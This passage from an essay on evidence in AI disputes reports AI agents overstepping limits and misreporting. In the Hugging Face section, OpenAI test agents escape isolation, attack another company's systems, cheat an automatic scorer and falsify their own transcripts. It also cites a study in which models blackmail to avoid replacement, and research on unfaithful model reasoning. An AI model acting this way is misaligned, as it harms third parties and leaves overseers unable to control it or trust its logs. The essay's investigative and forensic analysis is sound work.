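A sample can also come from the wrong period. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Chats from after the filter might show little about what ChatGPT did before it. A developer that fixes the purchasing agent after the €180,000 payment could likewise offer thousands of recent transcripts that show almost nothing about how the old version behaved.

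Even complete logs can be useless if too much of the text is hidden. When OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, its AI redaction tool had blacked out text more than 19 billion times, or about 950 times per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence. The publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes searching harder.

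### The publishers ask for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for destroying logs and concealing its ability to search them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 17 media organisations are behind the motion. Their main evidence is the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements. In May 2025, he said OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content and would need to design one.

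Monaco testified again in April 2026, after Wang found that he had been badly prepared the first time and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. He described Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block regurgitation. By June 2023, its staff had assembled 78 million de-identified chats. The News Plaintiffs say he admitted that OpenAI already had tools to search such chats for their articles. The public version of the motion blacks out most of his important answers, so outsiders can't tell how directly he contradicted his earlier statements.

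Before the motion, OpenAI had argued that it could not search all its chats and that Project Giraffe addressed a different question. Searching 78 million prepared chats is easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones, but 78 million is nearly four times the size of the sample that the parties spent months creating. OpenAI later said the 78 million chats had been available on an inspection machine since April 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its long fight against producing them.

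When the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying logs, they often group deleted chats with compressed ones. OpenAI can decompress a chat, as it did for the sample, but it says it can't restore a deleted one. The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and kept deleting chats after Wang's order of May 2025.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, while letting the publishers use them to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to treat it as established that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying and use of their articles, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

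OpenAI responded in August. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports its argument that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion, but the chronology is selective.

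The publishers want a finding on copying that would be hard to reconcile with the experts' counts. Courts usually reserve such severe penalties for deliberate misconduct, as in the Tesla case. If Stein or Wang finds that OpenAI was merely careless, it would seem fairer to let the jury hear about the 24 cases and the missing chats, and to make OpenAI pay for the wasted work.

The dispute over Project Giraffe also suggests that the customer in the purchasing dispute should start by asking which tests for missed approvals the developer's staff have already run, what data they used, and who can testify about the results. If the customer asks only whether the developer can search all its transcripts for missed approvals, the developer may truthfully say no.

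## The Hugging Face incident and what outside investigators could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 700 of them took part in the attack. Later that month, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices without a court order. The news publishers, who had asked for sanctions three weeks earlier, had needed court orders to see OpenAI's records.

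The researchers had to find out what the agents had done and, as far as OpenAI's terms allowed, why. An expert in a lawsuit would face the same questions, though the researchers were not working for a court or a claimant.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms they had agreed with OpenAI:

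- They would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July.
- METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.
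- The investigators could describe the general terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the investigators came back twice because the data was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30 per cent |
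| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 per cent |

The investigators estimated this share from a message board where the agents had left messages for one another, using a copy that OpenAI supplied. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them, though it probably missed some matches.

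While some transcripts were missing, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word on the message board, meant a stage in a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that gave orders to many others, and that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. An expert whose court deadline fell between the second and third visits would have missed both facts.

The customer in the purchasing dispute could use the same test. Its expert could pick 100 payments at random from the customer's bank statements and check whether the developer had produced a transcript for each. This test would be better than the one at OpenAI, because the bank statements would not come from the developer. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the investigators could not have noticed activity that was missing from both.

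### The model they could not run

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not replay it.

This limited how well they could answer the question OpenAI had added. The test asked agents to break into programs by using a particular flaw, and its designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents' written reasoning supports that conclusion, but the obvious check would be to rerun the test with only solvable tasks and see whether the agents still cheated.

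The investigators also could not examine the model's training. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why the agents obeyed one another's requests. Such training could be an important cause, but the seven questions did not cover it.

A developer has good reason to stop using a dangerous model, but a tribunal could order it to keep a sealed copy and run it in isolation for the experts. OpenAI says it encrypted the model and has not said it deleted it, so a replay may still be possible.

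The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. The interviews were friendly, with no oath or opposing lawyer. Vincent Monaco's testimony in the publishers' case took much longer to get, but it gave the publishers sworn answers they could compare with his earlier statements.

Before the inquiry began, METR published a list of what it thought outside investigators needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. The investigators got only some of what was on it.

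| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents, which they used to read transcripts |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar behaviour occurred | Outside the agreed questions |
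| Removal experiments, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed questions |

In a removal experiment, the developer retrains a model without some of the original data and compares the two versions. Suppose the customer in the purchasing dispute suspects that the developer rewarded the model too heavily for finishing tasks. If the original version skips approval in 3 per cent of replays and a version trained without those rewards skips it in 0.1 per cent, that is strong evidence that the rewards made skipping more likely. But retraining a large model can cost far more than €180,000, so a tribunal would rarely order it for a dispute of this size. Searching the training records would be much cheaper.

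### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics said the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They also objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and could redact the report, and that METR had a reason to be gentle because it needs OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not see how the agents first began to cooperate.

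Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions. They say that OpenAI answered their questions freely and supplied more data when they asked, and that, apart from removals noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

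Their reply is convincing about the quantity of data. OpenAI at first chose not to assemble a broader set because that would have taken much longer. It collected one after the investigators warned in their second draft that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. Their freedom to publish that warning seems to have given them some bargaining power.

More data from the same dates does not answer the complaint about which dates the investigators covered. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised its own systems after 13 July. The investigators examined neither. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did during the week of the attack, but it cannot show whether OpenAI should have expected the attack.

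An expert in a lawsuit might get less data than the outside investigators did, but would have more protection. A tribunal would settle disputes over the questions and the dates, and the developer could not edit the expert's report. The developer could ask for a confidential version, but the tribunal would still see the full text.

### When the system can alter its own log

The agents had falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. Skilful falsification would be harder to spot, and the investigators' main search missed at least one case they already knew about.

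Courts tend to trust automatic logs because software records events as they happen, before anyone is thinking about a lawsuit. This reason is weaker if the AI system can change what the log records. The English presumption that a computer was working properly would not help much, since a logging program can work properly and still store a false entry.

An expert in an AI dispute should therefore find out where each log was written and whether the agent could access it. They should also compare each log with records the agent did not control. If the purchasing agent's transcript contains an approval email from the manager but the customer's mail server has no such email, the transcript is probably wrong.

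The 7 per cent figure does not apply to AI logs in general. These agents were taking a hacking test and trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. A purchasing agent normally has no comparable reason to falsify a payment record. A party that wants a tribunal to disregard a log should at least have to show that the agent could have altered it.

### Using AI to read the evidence

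Many of the transcripts were extremely long. If each ran to a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to finish all 1,300. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI agents to search the transcripts, sort the messages and write summaries. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

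Most of the work went to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues admit several problems:

- One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and they did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It described one malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive.
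- They found no case in which the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say that, without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Both points seem right, and litigants will face the same choice whenever a case involves thousands of long transcripts.

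A US court would probably not admit METR's report on its own, because a private report is normally hearsay if a party offers it to prove what happened. The investigators would have to testify, and in federal court their methods would have to pass the Rule 702 reliability test. The other side would ask how often the AI made mistakes, and the investigators have no overall error rate to give.

The proposed Rule 707 would not fill this gap. The published draft applies Rule 702's reliability tests for experts to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. If an expert presents the AI's analysis, Rule 702 already applies. The draft is still under study, so its wording may change. For now, judges must use the existing rules to decide whether an expert has checked the AI's work or is only repeating it.

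People could check the AI's work by reading a random sample of the passages it marked as irrelevant. One person could read 1,000 passages of 500 words each in about 33 hours. If they found nothing important, the AI had probably missed something in fewer than three passages per 1,000. But 1,300 transcripts of a million words each contain 2.6 million such passages, so up to 7,800 could still matter.

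This kind of check can therefore support a claim about something common, such as how often agents discussed cheating, much better than a claim that something hardly ever happened. The investigators' AI scans found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. OpenAI might want to rely on that finding in court, but a few important passages would be enough to change it, and the investigators say they cannot rule out such passages.

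Experts could also have a second company's model repeat the search, then read the passages where the two models disagree. Developers would object to sending transcripts to a competitor, but the expert could run an openly available model on the developer's own machines. Tribunals should require experts to disclose which model they used and what they told it to look for. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, so a partisan expert could probably change theirs to get results more favourable to their side.

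### What each level of access can prove

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access. In their invented example, which resembles the purchasing dispute, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction nobody authorised. Three parties investigate the same events.

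| Access | Who has it | What they can conclude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box: weights and training records | The model's developer | Someone had planted bad examples in the training data, and these are linked to the behaviour | High |
| Grey-box: logs, prompts, documents and tool records | The financial firm | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the payment checks ran as configured | Medium |
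| Black-box: inputs and outputs | A regulator | The assistant repeatedly gave harmful advice, but the cause could be the model or what it was reading | Low |

Investigators often get some kinds of access but not others. Those at OpenAI had a form of grey-box access, with full transcripts and help from staff but no weights or training data. The customer in the purchasing dispute may have less.

The confidence ratings are also less reassuring in a lawsuit, because the party with white-box access is usually the developer, which may be trying to avoid paying damages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A tribunal might reasonably prefer a medium-confidence finding that both sides' experts have checked over a high-confidence one that only the developer could test.

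Investigators with only black-box access can't even be sure which model they are examining. In the example, the developer has updated the model by the time the regulator looks at it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to create a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet.

### Which evidence disappears first

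Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that will vanish soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest-lived:

1. The temporary memory of the chips running the model, which later calculations may overwrite within a single request.
2. The complete text the model received, including its instructions and any documents the software added. It usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it.
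3. Messages travelling between the agent and its tools.
4. The working memory of the computers that run the agent's software.
5. Logs, if the operator switched them on.
6. The collection of documents the agent can search, which changes as people edit it.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and any notes it keeps between tasks.
8. The weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it.

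The customer or the integrator may be able to save much of the short-lived evidence, but only if they set up recording before anything goes wrong. The weights and training records last longest and are often the most useful for explaining what happened, but they usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the party first affected by an incident therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

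This order only describes how fast evidence disappears if nobody deletes it on purpose. Weights can last for decades on a disk, but a developer may erase an old version to save space. The customer's first letter in the purchasing dispute should therefore ask the developer to keep the model version and its training records, as well as the logs.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep for investigators. They want complete inputs and outputs for every part of the system, with times and version numbers. For the purchasing agent, that would include the payment tool as well as the model. They also want developers to record what changed in each new version, including changes to the training data and the surrounding software. For each tool, developers should record any errors, how the agent got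 access, and the tool's state before and after use.

Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's inputs and written reasoning might help investigators tell which had happened.

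Ezell and colleagues accept that storing everything forever would be expensive and bad for privacy. They suggest a standard retention period that developers extend if an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that make purchases or financial decisions. The longer period would help the customer in the purchasing dispute, who may not notice a wrong payment for months. But some developers let approved business customers choose to have no data stored, and a customer that chose this for privacy could lose the best evidence for its own claim.

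They also want developers to set up secure ways in advance for investigators to use the original model, either on site or through a special connection. This would avoid much of the delay that could use up the time allowed by the JAMS deadlines.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, but it had to answer California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness about the Hugging Face attack, according to the state attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

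On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. Bonta says this broke California's law against unfair business practices and made the company a public nuisance, meaning its conduct harms or endangers the public at large.

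He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".

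OpenAI told reporters that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. It also said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", apparently the one by METR and Redwood. Because OpenAI calls the report both commissioned and independent, a lawyer would probably ask about the terms of the commission.

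No court has tested the allegations in Bonta's complaint, which he makes on "information and belief", meaning the state may not yet have direct proof. If they are accurate, OpenAI gave three invited researchers about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and gave the attorney general a few dozen redacted messages. The comparison is imperfect because Bonta asked about many incidents and the researchers studied one. But a company could plausibly be more open with researchers who had agreed to its terms than with an official who might sue it.

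California may not have to prove why the model attacked Hugging Face, because its case depends more on what OpenAI knew beforehand and what it told the public. The METR and Redwood report gives some relevant dates. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

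Bonta could argue that the outage was a warning. OpenAI could reply that it had paused the tests, looked for the problem and dealt with what it found. A court would need OpenAI's internal messages from those days and its records from May and June to decide between these arguments. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, so their report does not settle the dispute.

### What accident investigators can do

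In aviation, outside investigators do not need an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil air crash in the country and some other transport accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, examine wreckage and order tests. Manufacturers and airlines can send technical staff to help, but the Board keeps out lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants. It then publishes its view of the probable cause.

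A similar body for AI could set its own dates and questions. It would also have less reason to worry about losing future access after a critical report. But it would need the power to make a developer keep a withdrawn model and run it again, which air crash investigators rarely think about.

A public body would also have to decide which incidents to investigate. The Decoder reports that by May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at four companies. A public body might investigate a few of the most serious incidents each year. It would be very unlikely to spend months on a missing €180,000, although its findings about a model could help customers who had used the same version.

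US law limits how those customers could use such findings. Congress has barred anyone from using the Board's accident reports, including its conclusions about the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. Under the Board's rules, however, parties can use its investigators' factual reports. Its staff may testify about facts they observed but may not give opinions on the cause. The two sides in a crash case can therefore start from the same facts, but they have to hire their own experts to explain them.

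This arrangement may encourage companies to speak more freely, because the official conclusion cannot be used against them in a lawsuit, and it prevents a jury from simply adopting the agency's answer. In England, by contrast, the Court of Appeal in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) allowed a claimant to rely on an official air accident report in a damages claim and left the judge to decide how much weight to give it.

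Copying the American ban for AI could disadvantage claimants. After a plane crash, the victims' lawyers can often afford an engineer to interpret the official factual findings. In an AI dispute, finding the cause may take thousands of replays of a model that only the developer and the investigators can run. A customer who could use the logs but not the replay results would still lack the most expensive part of the evidence.

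A better rule would probably let courts see the test results and exclude only the investigators' opinions about who was to blame. In the purchasing dispute, a tribunal could learn that the model skipped approval in 30 of 1,000 replays with the integrator's instructions and in 2 of 1,000 with clearer ones. Each side's expert could argue about what those numbers mean, and the customer would not have to pay for the replays.

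## The ChatGPT death lawsuits and departure from a specification

The approval rule in the purchasing dispute is one sentence with a number in it, so a tribunal that knows what counts as approval can tell from a few records whether the agent broke it. People use ChatGPT for homework, legal questions and personal troubles, and no contract schedule sets out rules for it. The closest thing to a specification is the Model Spec, a long public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death are now asking courts to judge both the model's conduct and the rules themselves.

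### How OpenAI's rules changed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers amended the complaint in October and, according to Ostrovsky (2025), this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers compare three versions of OpenAI's rules on self-harm.

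| Version | What OpenAI wanted the model to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, give crisis contacts, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations", try to prevent imminent harm, not encourage or enable self-harm, and never quit the conversation |

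The February version also left self-harm off the list of disallowed content. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where they say OpenAI still required the model to refuse outright. They also say OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent, and that this made it impossible for the model to recognise a dangerous request.

The lawyers say the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm, but the text they quote is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. A user who only described feeling hopeless might not have been asking for such content. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal is a bad way to treat someone in distress. But the lawyers cite an alternative from a group of clinicians, who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond at once by saying it is not human and directing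 the user to people who can help.

Publishing a new Model Spec does not change a model's weights, but the lawyers also write as if OpenAI reprogrammed ChatGPT by doing so. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in that form for training, although parts of it came from earlier training guidance. The family therefore needs training records to show whether OpenAI trained the model Adam used on the changed rules. His use rose sharply after February 2025, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. That fits the lawyers' theory, but his use could have risen for other reasons.

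### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to TechSpot, the company argues that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" contributed to the harm, and relies on terms of service that bar users from asking for advice about self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says the chat history shows that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

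OpenAI's argument about its terms of service seems weak. The terms set rules for users and don't settle what the model should do after a user breaks them. OpenAI will also have trouble calling such conversations unforeseeable, because it wrote detailed instructions for handling them.

The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest the model often followed the rule about offering help. But it could have followed that rule 100 times and still broken the rule against enabling self-harm, so a court would have to read the referrals with the answers around them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted the chats selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It later added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts secret.

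### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases for joint management and paused the cases until another judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

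Other cases are proceeding separately. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let one lawsuit proceed despite a similar case in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026.

A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes a ruling against the chatbot company Character.AI, in which the court treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Under that approach, a rule about when to end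 a conversation looks like part of the design. A single bad answer is harder to classify, because it consists entirely of words but may result from how the developer trained the model.

### Broken rules, unsafe rules and conflicting rules

A claimant can criticise a model and its specification in three ways, and each needs different proof.

| Claim | In *Raine* | What would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|
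| The model broke its rules | It enabled self-harm despite a rule against doing so | Full transcripts and the version of the rules then in force |
| The rules were unsafe | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking | Internal discussion of the change, safety tests, evidence from clinicians |
| The rules conflicted or were vague | The model had to stay in the conversation without making things worse | Tests of how the model, and human readers, resolve the conflict |

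The family relies mostly on the second and third claims. Edelson PC says ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". This makes it awkward to argue that the model departed from its design, although lawyers can plead alternative theories.

OpenAI has provided some support for the first claim. On the day the family sued, it wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, and that the model might eventually give an answer that goes against those safeguards. The family's lawyers call this explanation a distraction from the decision to drop the refusal rule.

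California law would allow a claim based only on departure from a specification. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or specifications, or from other units of the same product. The usual example is a single cracked bottle. The family did not plead a manufacturing defect, and the claim would fit awkwardly because every copy of a model version has the same weights. A court would have to accept that a product can differ from its specifications in every unit sold.

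The family instead alleges a design defect. Under California law, it can prove this by showing either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Under either test, OpenAI could lose even if the model followed the Model Spec perfectly. The document would mainly be evidence of what OpenAI intended and which dangers it had thought about.

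### Measuring compliance with a long rulebook

The result of a compliance test depends heavily on the test's format. Edelson PC points out that GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in one self-harm category, apparently when testers asked single questions. It scored 73.5 per cent in a later test with several rounds of conversation. An expert who used only single questions would have missed the problem. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it has developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

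Researchers have begun to test models against their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how the models should behave. It used the developers' own models as judges, which makes it hard for a developer to argue that the grading was biased against it. It still found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

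In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that forced models to choose between two legitimate principles. The answers of twelve leading models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. They also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and found that all five violated it in the same scenario far more often where the twelve models disagreed most. They took this as a sign that the specification was contradictory or unclear in those scenarios.

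They also had three AI models grade whether answers complied. The graders' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each grader had passed half of the answers, any two would have disagreed about 29 per cent of the time. These were deliberately hard cases, so graders would probably disagree much less often about a rule like the €50,000 limit.

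A tribunal should therefore be wary of an expert who reports that a model "complied in 94 per cent of tests" without saying how often graders disagreed. It could ask both sides' experts to grade the same 200 answers before seeing each other's marks. If their marks differ on 60 answers, the parties probably disagree about what the rule means, which is a question for the tribunal.

### Six unapproved payments in 400 runs

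The purchasing dispute has a clearer rule, so an expert can count breaches and focus on their cause. The figures here are invented. The customer's expert replays the €180,000 request 400 times on the original model version, with the integrator's system prompt. The agent pays without approval in 6 of the replays, or 1.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit this result, is about 0.6 to 3.2 per cent.

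She then removes the integrator's prompt and runs the request another 400 times, and the agent makes no unapproved payments. She uses Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the difference. If the prompt had no effect, each of the six failures would have been about equally likely to fall in either set of runs. All six would then fall in the same set about once in 32 times, as often as six coin tosses all land on the same side. The test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

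This is fairly good evidence that something about the prompt made unapproved payments more likely, but it does not mean there is a 97 per cent chance that the prompt was to blame. If she had tried 20 changes, none of which mattered, she could have had a nearly even chance of getting at least one result this striking, so the tribunal should ask how many comparisons she ran.

It should also ask what the agent did in the second set of runs. The prompt contains the approval rule, but it probably also tells the agent that its job is to pay invoices. Without the prompt, the agent might have tried to pay in only 40 of the 400 runs. Even if it still skipped approval 1.5 per cent of the times it tried to pay, there would be a better than even chance of seeing no failures in 40 attempts.

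The result also does not show that the integrator wrote a bad prompt, because the wording may have been clear and a better model might have followed it. The expert could learn more by rewriting one sentence of the prompt and keeping the rest, but that takes many more runs. If the new sentence cut the rate from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, she would need about 1,550 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

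The comparison also does not prove what caused the disputed payment. With no failures in 400 runs, the true failure rate without the prompt could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, half the rate she measured with it. In that case, about half of the failures seen with the prompt would have happened without it, and a tribunal could not find that the prompt more likely than not caused the payment.

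### When the failure does not happen again

If the developer's expert runs the agent 300 times and sees no unapproved payments, the expert can rule out failure rates much above 1 per cent, but not lower ones, so the customer could still be right. An agent that skipped approval 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A common shortcut for estimating the 1 per cent limit is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

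A 1 per cent rate would mean about 30 unapproved payments in 3,000. If the true rate were one in 3,000, the customer would expect about one such payment, and the developer's expert would see none in 300 runs about 90 per cent of the time. Replays without an unapproved payment therefore cannot disprove a log that records one. A party that disputes the log needs evidence that the log is wrong, such as a conflicting bank record.

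Replays can also understate the problem if the model treats them as a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The study did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the result does not prove that the belief caused the difference. An expert should still use realistic supplier names and a payment tool that responds normally, and check the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test.

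### Changing inputs and comparing versions

An expert can change one input at a time without access to the weights, but needs the original prompt, documents and tool settings, and permission to run the right version of the model. The method's error rate depends mostly on the number of runs, and the other side can repeat the experiment.

Random variation is the main problem, and engineers can now remove some of it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the random choice of words switched off. They still got 80 different answers, because the server grouped its calculations differently depending on how busy it was. After they rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A developer that ran its agents this way could exactly reproduce the run that led to a payment, but installing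 the software later will not recreate a run made without it.

Comparing versions requires the developer to have kept more than one. If the agent skipped approval in 2 of 4,000 runs before an update and 60 of 4,000 afterwards, the update almost certainly mattered. It is harder to find out which part of the update mattered. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and it began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests before release had generally looked good. The update had combined several changes, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even with the weights, the training records and the staff, OpenAI said only that these changes together had probably caused the excessive flattery.

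### Reading what the model wrote

If the developer recorded the model's written reasoning, an expert can read it with only the transcript. Some developers show customers a summary instead, so the customer should ask for the original text.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how complete such reasoning is by giving models questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In the other cases, an expert reading the reasoning would have missed the hint's effect on the answer.

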